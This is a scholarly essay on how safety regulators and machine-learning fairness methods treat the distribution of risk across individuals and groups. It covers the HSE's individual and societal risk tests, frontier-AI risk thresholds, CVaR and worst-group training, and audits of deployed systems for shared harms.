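There is some evidence that most people want to avoid catastrophes. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one life in a population of N with independent risks of 1/N for everyone. Their results suggest that a majority prefer the certain loss.

But the victim in this comparison is still unidentified, so each person's risk can be 1/N in both options. The certain loss resembles deployment B, where the victim is chosen at random. Choosing the certain loss therefore doesn't commit anyone to accepting deployment A, where one known person bears all the risk. An evaluator who considers both personal risks and the number of deaths can rank B above independent risks, and independent risks above A. Keeney's conflict is sharper because an evaluator who considers only the number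 of deaths has to treat A and B alike. The trade-off remains, though, because real choices about hazards seldom include an option with exactly one randomly chosen victim.

Deaths can also do more damage when they happen together. If 100 people die in different towns, other people can usually take over their work and care for their children. If they are the whole population of a village, its school, clinic and council disappear too. Gajdos and colleagues mention the smaller case of two parents whose deaths in the same accident orphan their child.

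The most serious version concerns future generations. Suppose one death among 100 people prevents the birth of 2 descendants, while the death of all 100 ends the community and prevents the birth of 1,000. One certain death then means the loss of 3 lives, counting the descendants who are never born. A 1% chance that everyone dies means an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,100 = 11 lives. Fleurbaey accepts that it may be reasonable to prefer the certain death here. People who don't regard preventing someone's existence as a harm will reject the calculation.

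Neither argument requires extra weight for large numbers. Once the evaluator counts the lost school or the lost descendants, avoiding the catastrophe has the better expected total. Fleurbaey, whose own rule ranks shared risks first, therefore suspects that the intuition comes from worry about later generations. His model covers everyone relevant, including future people, so it leaves no such loss uncounted.

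Fleurbaey's 2006 paper addresses the remaining intuition using small sums of money. A 1/n chance that all n people gain $10 seems fairer than a certain $10 gain for one of them. By symmetry, a 1/n risk that they all lose $10 should be better than a certain $10 loss for one of them. He thinks the same judgement should hold for premature death, since it is a bigger loss.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because someone can care about equality when losses are small and about the number of victims when losses are grave. Fleurbaey allows for this and calls it a "triage" preference. Someone with this preference might think it less bad for one person to die painfully than for two to die without pain. But giving extra weight to large accidents can lead to more deaths. A regulator who counts 100 deaths in one accident as 200 would rather prevent that accident than save 150 people from dying in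 separate accidents.

### How safety regulators use two tests

Regulators have mostly avoided choosing between the two concerns by testing for both. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) begins with each person's risk. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, gives these guidelines for the yearly risk of death:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
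- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable if the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

HSE bases the upper limits on the idea that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". Below those limits, it relies mainly on comparing costs with benefits. The limits rarely decide a case, because the risks in most industries are far below them. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate among construction workers was about 1 in 21,000.

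The average risk can be low even when some people face risks that such a limit should protect them from. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s, which looks broadly acceptable. But HSE noted that some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk, so it took enforcement action despite the low average.

Radiation protection has similar limits. British and EU rules normally limit doses to 20 millisieverts a year for workers and 1 for members of the public. Suppose one expert could repair a reactor and receive 60 millisieverts, while six less experienced workers would take longer and receive 15 each. The expert's repair would have a lower total dose, 60 millisieverts instead of 90, but it normally wouldn't be allowed because it exceeds the limit for a single worker.

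The second test concerns accidents that kill many people. A frequency-number curve, or FN curve, shows how often accidents kill N or more people, for each value of N. HSE's main criterion is a single point on such a graph. Under this criterion, an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from the risk posed by the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

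A site can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a tank of toxic gas fails once every 2,000 years on average. Ten housing blocks with 60 residents each surround it, and the gas is equally likely to blow towards any one of them, where it would kill everyone. To protect the blocks, the operator considers a barrier that would always channel the gas towards a farmhouse where two people live.

| | Limit | No barrier | With barrier |
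|---|---|---|---|
| Highest personal risk per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Frequency of 50 or more deaths per year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0 |
| Expected deaths per year | none set here | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Without the barrier, every resident's risk is within the personal limit, but large accidents are two and a half times as frequent as the second test allows. Adding the barrier brings their frequency within that limit and cuts expected deaths by 97%, but it exposes the two people in the farmhouse to five times the permitted risk. A regulator who considered only total harm would approve the barrier.

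HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, applied both tests to chemical sites. It turned the single point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so the highest tolerable frequency of accidents killing N or more people is 0.01/N a year. That is 1 in 1,000 a year for 10 or more deaths and 1 in 10,000 for 100 or more. If every accident at a site kills the same number of people, the line limits expected deaths to 0.01 a year, without giving large accidents the extra weight that a steeper line would.

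HSE's documents don't fully agree on whether the size of an accident should matter in itself. The withdrawn guidance reported that research had questioned formulas that give extra weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that decisions about the cost of safety should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

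The two tests also had unequal legal force. The withdrawn guidance said that HSE would not enforce reductions in purely societal risk, the risk of accidents with many victims. It asked operators to make affordable improvements voluntarily. But operators had to act on personal risks above the limit almost regardless of cost.

A hazard that passes both tests can still kill people. If 10,000 people each have a separate yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, one person dies every two years on average, even if there is never a large accident. Operators must therefore keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The chemical guidance valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a proposal that operators might have to spend up to ten times the benefit, with a higher ratio for people already at greater risk. Inspectors could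 also demand more where there were hospitals, children or elderly people nearby. These ratios give priority to people at higher risk, much as prioritarianism favours those who are worse off.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed thresholds in several industries and found that many regulators use both an individual and a societal risk test. US nuclear regulators apply the individual test to people within 1 mile of a plant and the societal test to the population within 50 miles.

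Many regulators use the same figure for individual risk, 1 in a million a year, but their limits for large accidents vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency is 1 in a million a year under a British threshold for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in 100 billion a year under a Swiss threshold for fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators appear to have copied the individual risk figure from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

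### What proposals for AI have borrowed

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define limits on acceptable risk and use them to help set capability thresholds. While risk estimates remain unreliable, they want these limits to inform decisions but not determine them. They describe both of the regulators' tests, but their framework for AI doesn't include a separate limit for the most exposed person. Instead, companies and regulators would choose a type of harm, a period, an area and an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues think limits may be especially warranted where a single event causes large-scale harm, a concern closer to the second test.

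Later proposals also measure risk mainly by events and totals. Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk society will accept, and want it eventually expressed as probability multiplied by severity. One of their examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) advises a developer to state its tolerance for chemical and biological risks as a probability and a number of deaths. Anterola and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, base misuse thresholds on expected harm, calculated with the formula described earlier.

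Neither these proposals nor California's SB 53 limits any one person's risk. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries resembles HSE's criterion for major accidents, but HSE specifies a numerical frequency, while SB 53 requires only a "foreseeable and material risk".

Ziosi and colleagues cite the limits on individual risk for British nuclear plants, but such limits are hard to adapt to AI because harm from an AI system can occur anywhere. The people most exposed to a chemical plant usually live close to it, while those most exposed to an AI system may share only a language, a job or a medical condition.

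Several writers have turned instead to aviation, where US regulators limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on similar failure rates for high-risk AI. A failure rate, however, is another average that doesn't show who is harmed by the failures.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to this neglect of individuals in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who distinguished between an individual and a societal scale for valuing harm. On the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr thought autocracies and military organisations rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use a mixture of both. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the militarisation of US AI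 policy is shifting that policy towards the societal scale.

Their evidence comes mainly from defence and national security, so it may not apply to AI policy in general. Starr also associated autocracies with treating the social cost of accidents as proportional to expected harm. But a democratic regulator can use that measure too, as HSE did for chemical sites, alongside a limit on each person's risk.

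## Risk measures that compare groups in machine learning

A developer can seldom estimate every user's personal risk, but can often measure how well a system works for each group of users. A group's average loss is its subgroup risk. If a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for one accent and 40% for another, the overall error rate does not show the difference. Researchers have proposed several training methods that account for such differences, and one of them uses mathematics taken directly from finance.

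### From states of the world to groups

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, apply a risk measure to the list of subgroup risks. Their construction has three steps:

1. For each value s of a sensitive feature such as race or gender, calculate the subgroup risk Lₛ.
2. Treat these numbers as a random variable L, which takes the value Lₛ with a probability equal to that group's share of the population.
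3. Choose the classifier that makes R(L) as small as possible, where R is a risk measure.

The probabilities here describe which group a randomly drawn person belongs to, whereas in finance they describe uncertainty about the state of the world. The expected value of L is the average loss over everybody, so ordinary training is the special case in which R is the expectation. Williamson and Menon call a classifier perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss.

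They require R to satisfy seven axioms. Five (convexity, positive homogeneity, monotonicity, translation invariance and lower semicontinuity, a technical condition on limits) amount to the coherence axioms from finance, and the sixth is law invariance. The seventh, aversity, requires R to exceed the mean of the subgroup risks unless those risks are all equal. The expected loss satisfies every axiom except aversity, so aversity is the axiom that makes R sensitive to inequality between groups.

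For a positively homogeneous risk measure, convexity is equivalent to subadditivity. Williamson and Menon defend convexity by arguing that, without it, a developer could lower the measured risk just by dividing people into finer groups.

Any measure of this kind equals the mean of the subgroup risks plus a deviation, which is zero if those risks are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose four groups of equal size have average losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. The mean is 0.15. CVaR for the worst half of the population is (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25, so the deviation is 0.10.

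With α as the share outside the tail, CVaR averages over the worst 1 − α of the probability. Each of n equal groups holds 1/n of it, so the tail contains n(1 − α) groups:

| α | Groups in the tail | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.2875 |
| 0.75 or more | the worst one | 0.40 |

The scale runs from counting only the average to counting only the worst group. Williamson and Menon connect the average with Harsanyi's impartial observer. Counting only the worst group corresponds to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a just society makes its worst-off group as well off as possible.

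Their formula for a finite number of groups averages the nα highest subgroup risks, which contradicts these limits. At α = 0.75 it would average the top three groups and give 0.18 instead of 0.40. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) has the correct count, n(1 − α), and so does the objective that Williamson and Menon propose for training:

η + [max(L₁ − η, 0) + … + max(Lₙ − η, 0)] / (n(1 − α)).

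Training minimises this objective over both the classifier and η. Groups whose loss is below η drop out of the sum, so training concentrates on the others. In the example with α = 0.5 and η = 0.10, only the group with a loss of 0.40 stays in the sum, and the objective is 0.10 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.25.

Williamson and Menon tried this on synthetic data and on Adult, a standard set of US census records, with gender as the sensitive feature. They varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 over 100 random splits of the data. As α rose, the classifiers became less accurate, but their true positive rates differed less between the groups. The trade-off was about as good as that of an earlier method designed for fairness.

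This test is modest because, with two equally weighted groups, CVaR is only a weighted average of the two losses until α reaches 0.5, and the larger loss after that. In a further experiment, almost everyone in the data had their own group, so CVaR applied to individual losses. A high α then made the classifier's scores more similar across people.

### Swapping losses between groups

Suppose the poorest users have a loss of 0.40 and the richest have a loss of 0.05. A second classifier swaps these two losses and changes nothing else. Since the groups are equally large, L has the same distribution as before, so every measure that satisfies the seven axioms gives both classifiers the same score.

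Williamson and Menon consider this clearly desirable, because a group's identity shouldn't affect how much its losses count. That is anonymity applied to groups, and it is reasonable if all groups start equally well off. A prioritarian will object that the same loss is worse for people who are already badly off, and subgroup risks contain no information about how well off people already are.

An optional set of group weights can supply some of it. If the poorest group has a weight of 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, the results depend on who bears the high loss:

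| | Poorest group at 0.40 | Richest group at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| CVaR, worst half of the weight | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Worst group | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Weights don't change the last row, so they cannot help an evaluator who looks only at the worst group. Williamson and Menon mention 0.9 and 0.1 as example weights for two groups, but leave the choice of weights to the user.

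### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train neural networks to minimise the highest subgroup risk. They mainly want to prevent networks from relying on shortcuts. In their Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so a network can score well by recognising the background and then fail on the few waterbirds photographed on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men, so a network can fail on blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" can mislead the network.

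The table gives accuracy in percent, first on average and then for the worst group.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Worst-group training, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

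On two of the three datasets, changing the objective alone achieved almost nothing. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. The difference between groups appears only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early, or strongly penalized large weights, so that the network could not fit every example and had to make trade-offs between groups.

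They report that this lowers average accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with ordinary training stopped equally early, and by 1 to 4 points compared with ordinary training run to the end. In the second comparison, accuracy for the worst group in CelebA rises by 47 points.

The gains depend on the makeup of each group staying as it was in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell substantially for most existing methods. A hospital's model trained to serve one minority group well could fail in the same way if that group's age distribution changed.

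### Training without group labels

Worst-group training requires a group label for every training example, and many services don't collect these labels. CVaR doesn't need them, because it can be computed as the average loss over the worst-served tenth of all users. Any group that makes up at least a tenth of users has an average loss no higher than this, so lowering CVaR lowers the upper bound on the group's average loss. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) lists fairness with unknown group membership as a use for risk measures.

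Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a close relative of CVaR. If ℓ is an individual's loss, they minimise

η + C √(E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²]).

Losses below η don't count, and those above it are squared. The constant C grows as the smallest group the developer wants to protect gets smaller.

The robust objective was meant to prevent a feedback loop. People tend to leave a service that works badly for them, so the next version learns from fewer of them and works even worse for those who remain. In one simulation, two groups started with the same size and similar accuracy. Under ordinary training, random fluctuations were enough to start the loop, and after 500 rounds one group had nearly disappeared from the data. With the robust objective, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

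Hashimoto and colleagues also tested text prediction on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers each retyped tweets from one dialect with the system's help, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the African-American English tweets, the robust objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight decline for Standard American English. The workers were assigned a dialect, so the study doesn't show how native speakers would have reacted.

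The ceiling can be far above the error rate of any real group. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of people, the worst-served tenth has an error rate of 100%, even if every real group has a rate of 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups with a history of discrimination. Mislabelled examples also have high losses, so they can look like a neglected minority.

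Trying to protect very small unknown groups can make a classifier useless. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) cites a proof that, below a critical group size, the solution is a uniform classifier, which gives every answer the same probability for everyone.

### Measuring risk within each group first

The construction from *Fairness risk measures* starts from the average loss in each group, so the spread of losses within a group doesn't affect it. In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) replace the average with a risk measure. They first measure the risk for people who share both a true class and a group, such as women who have public health insurance. They then combine the risks across groups within each class, and finally across classes.

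For two groups with shares π₁ and π₂ and risks r₁ and r₂, the second stage is

π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + κπ₁π₂|r₁ − r₂|,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for a difference. With more groups, one version adds κ times the average excess over the mean. In the four-group example with κ = 1, the excess is 0.25 for one group in four, so the result is 0.15 + 0.25 / 4 = 0.2125.

This builds on the systemic risk measures of Almen and Dentcheva. Under their definition of law invariance, two systems get the same score if the joint distribution of all the units' losses is the same, but the score can change when two units swap losses. An evaluator can therefore use a stricter risk measure for one group than for another, which the seven axioms don't allow.

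Dentcheva and Tian compared their classifier with a plain linear one on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000, and on US data about public health insurance. They trained the insurance classifiers on data from California and tested them on data from eight states. The table shows the true positive rate in the worst-served group divided by the rate in the best-served group, averaged over 100 runs.

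| Data and groups | Plain classifier | Systemic risk measure |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 sexes | 0.833 | 0.953 |
| Income, 3 racial groups | 0.743 | 0.876 |
| Insurance, 2 sexes | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Insurance, 5 racial groups | 0.747 | 0.819 |
| Insurance, 10 combinations of sex and race | 0.565 | 0.665 |

An older method that limits the covariance between predictions and the sensitive feature did as well as the new method for sex on the income data. But with ten groups, all three of the other fairness methods did worse than the plain classifier. The new method was also less affected by errors in the recorded sex than a method with an explicit equality constraint. When Dentcheva and Tian recorded the wrong sex for 20% of the training examples, the new method's ratio fell from 0.953 to 0.946, while the other method's fell from 0.939 to 0.903.

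On the insurance data, changing κ for the groups made almost no difference. The improvement came from the third stage, which balances people with and without coverage, rather than from the comparison between groups. With ten groups, the quality score rose from 0.688 to 0.710 in Massachusetts but fell from 0.675 to 0.640 in Texas. Dentcheva and Tian describe the gains as having essentially no downside because the average score over all eight states barely changed, but that average doesn't show the losses in some states.

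### Insurance premiums

Insurers use risk measures to set prices, and a price can depend on a protected trait even if the formula doesn't mention it. Marginal fairness requires that a slight change in the distribution of the trait leave the price unchanged. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) changes the probabilities used in the calculation so that the price meets this requirement, while keeping the conditional expected losses the same.

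*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) limits the ratio between premiums instead. If two people differ only in a sensitive trait, the lower premium must be at least a fraction α of the higher one, and together the premiums must cover the expected claims. Suppose two equally large groups with the same cars and driving records have expected claims of $400 and $600 per person. If the insurer aims to break even, the premiums are:

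| α | Lower premium | Higher premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | $400 | $600 |
| 0.8 | $444 | $556 |
| 1 | $500 | $500 |

The rule sets no limit for people whose other characteristics differ. If members of one group mostly live in districts with more thefts, they can pay far more than everybody else at any value of α.

### A vehicle that distributes risk

In traffic, the people at risk are few enough that a computer can estimate each person's risk, so there is no need to group them. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that generates many possible paths for a car and calculates every road user's risk on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected injury on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate depends on speed, mass, angle and point of impact, and on whether the person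 is inside a vehicle, but not on age or gender.

A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better option. Among the acceptable paths, the software minimises a cost that also includes comfort and travel time. The part of the cost that concerns risk has four components:

- the average risk over all road users,
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users,
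- the greatest injury anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability, and
- a reduction for risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

Suppose that on one path the car's passenger, another driver and a cyclist face risks of 1, 1 and 10 in 10,000, and on another path all three face a risk of 5 in 10,000. The average risk, in the same units, is 4 on the first path and 5 on the second. The average difference in risk between two people is 6 on the first path and 0 on the second. If the two averages have equal weight and nothing else differs, their sums are 10 and 5, so the car takes the second path, accepting a higher total risk to protect the cyclist.

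Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, alongside a selfish planner that counts only the car's own risk and a standard one that leaves risk out. They compared the 100 highest risks for each kind of road user. Other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under their planner than under the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks because they have no protection in a crash.

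The accidents in the simulation are weaker evidence, because there were few of them and total harm to other road users was about the same with the selfish planner. Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of the test because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. They gave the components equal weights as an example and think society should choose the actual weights.

### Equality by making things worse

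Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have argued that many fairness methods in machine learning level down, achieving equality by making the better-served groups worse off. A classifier with group losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 becomes perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition if it makes enough extra mistakes on the first three groups to raise their losses to 0.40. Parfit's objection applies in practice here, because a developer can make a classifier worse for one group.

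A monotonic measure cannot fall unless some group's loss falls, so it never rewards raising one group's loss to close a gap. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation can violate monotonicity. For two groups of equal size, the standard deviation is half the gap between their losses, so losses of 0.10 and 0.20 with a multiplier of 2 give 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. If the first group's loss rises to 0.20, the result falls to 0.20. This rule is convex but fails monotonicity, whereas Williamson and Menon exclude it because they believe it isn't convex.

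Some monotone measures don't penalise levelling down, which makes better-off groups worse off without helping anyone. Suppose four equally sized groups have losses of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. If the first three losses all rise to 0.40, the worst group's loss is unchanged, so worst-group training doesn't penalise the change. CVaR for the worst half rises from 0.25 to 0.40, but it would stay at 0.25 if only one of the groups at 0.05 rose to 0.10. A developer can fix this by giving the overall mean some weight or by using leximin to break ties.

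The vehicle planner can reward levelling down. If the only people at risk are a passenger at 1 in 10,000 and a cyclist at 10 in 10,000, the average risk is 5.5 and the difference is 9, for a total of 14.5. Raising the passenger's risk to 10 lowers the total to 10 without helping the cyclist. The planner's other components might outweigh this effect, but a monotone rule, such as the average plus half the difference, would avoid the problem.

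Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, examine which decision rules give the best combinations of fairness and benefit to the decision maker. They prove that these rules set a separate threshold for each group on a person's probability of success, such as the probability of repaying a loan. Under some fairness scores, the threshold is an upper limit, so people with a lower chance of success are chosen over people with a higher one. For example, a bank that must have equal repayment rates among its borrowers in two groups could comply by refusing the safest applicants in one group.

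Wilms and Heitz find that the best combinations depend on the population, the benefits at stake and the fairness score, but not on the algorithm. If a score rewards levelling down, a better algorithm therefore can't fix that. Their framework also covers scores based on the worst-off group or on priority for the disadvantaged, which developers can use if they don't want to reward equality for its own sake.

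### Small groups and chance

Subgroup risks are estimated from samples, and the estimates are least reliable for the smallest groups. Dentcheva and Tian note that a ratio of 0.85 between two groups might reflect serious unfairness in a sample of 10,000 but could easily be due to chance in a sample of 50.

When each group's sample is small, the highest observed error rate tends to exaggerate the true highest rate. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% for each of 20 groups, and a tester checks 50 people from each. The highest observed rate will be about 18.5% on average. The half of the groups with the highest observed rates will average about 13%, so a CVaR with a broad tail exaggerates much less than the maximum does. An evaluator can also test whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would produce, as Dentcheva and Tian do with a chi-square test.

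In training, by contrast, a model can appear to serve a small group better than it does. For one Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than in training for the smallest group, but only 1 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

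In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025) prove that, with high probability, the true value of a risk measure over groups, such as CVaR, is no higher than its value in the sample plus a calculated margin. Their training method minimises this upper limit directly. The main guarantee becomes useless if every example is its own group, so they prove a separate one for that case. These guarantees can't make up for missing data, so a wide margin for a small group is often a reason to collect more.

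### Harm inside the chosen groups

The choice of groups determines which inequalities a measure can detect. Suppose a classifier has these error rates for four equally large groups:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Group Y | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Comparisons by sex and between X and Y each show no difference. Dentcheva and Tian cite work by Michael Kearns and colleagues that demonstrates this effect. Comparing all four combinations solves the problem here, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial groups, six age bands and four levels of education make 240 groups, and a test sample of 5,000 people would contain an average of about 21 from each.

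Another response is to measure the spread of losses inside each group. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does this with data on nursery school applications, grouped by whether the family's finances are labelled "convenient" or "inconvenient". It calculates an upper bound on CVaR separately for each group, so the results reflect the losses of the worst-served members even when the group's average is good. The first stage of Dentcheva and Tian's method has a similar purpose.

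They also checked whether increasing equality between groups had reduced equality within them. Each person received a benefit of 0 for being wrongly turned down, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for being wrongly approved. They then used an inequality index to split the total inequality of benefits into a part between groups and a part within them. Compared with the plain classifier, their method reduced inequality within groups by 3% to 6% on the income data and by about 10% on the insurance data. Every method that imposed equality between groups as a constraint slightly increased inequality within them.

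This index depends on the classifier's mistakes, so it can't show who was already badly off or whether the people the classifier rejected were also rejected by every other system they applied to.

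## Finding out who is harmed by deployed systems

Researchers have compared automated systems' decisions with patients' medical records and followed job applicants from one employer to the next. They have found serious harm from systems whose average results looked acceptable.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US hospitals use software to choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes that offer extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product, which scored patients by their predicted health care costs. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, because unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with similar illnesses.

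Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One receives $10,000 of care a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives $6,000. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 and its predictions are perfect, it admits the first patient and leaves out the second. The prediction error is zero for both, so the subgroup risks in the last section would not differ.

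Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places had stayed the same, 288 of every 1,000 would have gone to different patients.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a system as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to ask who chose the target, who benefits and who bears the errors, and to count burdens that never appear as errors, such as the time a welfare claimant spends on an appeal.

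*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that this evidence comes from only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, such programmes assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. If patients with milder illnesses would benefit more, choosing the sickest could do less good in total, though a prioritarian might still prefer it.

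### Several systems, the same victims

Suppose two employers use different hiring tools to screen the same 100 qualified applicants, and each tool wrongly rejects 10 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that both tools reject a given applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

| Average result for 100 applicants | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 20 | 20 |
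| People rejected by one tool only | 18 | 0 |
| People rejected by both | 1 | 10 |

An audit of either tool finds a 10% error rate in both cases, and the total number of errors across the two tools is also the same. To tell the cases apart, someone has to match the two lists of names.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, the overall quality of decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for each user alone. They call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture.

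Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the people being judged. If k systems have failure rates f₁ to fₖ, their measure is

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × … × fₖ).

In the hiring example, H is 1 for independent errors and 10 for identical ones. Experiments tested whether shared data raises H by training models for different tasks, either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally had a higher H than those trained on separate samples, although the error rates were nearly the same. On US census data, H was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals, so comparing groups would have missed much of the effect.

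Sharing a large pretrained model had less consistent effects. In the image experiments, classifiers trained from scratch failed together more often than those built on a shared model. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the shared model's much broader training data may have kept the classifiers from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, comparing three systems on each of eleven datasets. The expected rates below are the products of the three systems' error rates.

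| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Improvements to one system did little for the cases that every system got wrong. On average, only 10% of the errors a system corrected were cases that both competitors had also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. One of Amazon's updates corrected 303 errors on WAIMAI, and for each one, at least one competitor had already been right.

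Toups and colleagues also compared models that diagnose skin disease with dermatologists. The models were more likely to be all correct or all wrong on images of darker skin, whereas the dermatologists' agreement didn't vary with skin tone. But the dermatologists agreed more overall than the models did, so replacing software with people would not necessarily give patients more independent opinions.

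### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's models recommended or rejected each applicant, and some models were used for several positions. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone a model rejected.

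Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold in US guidelines. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have passed.

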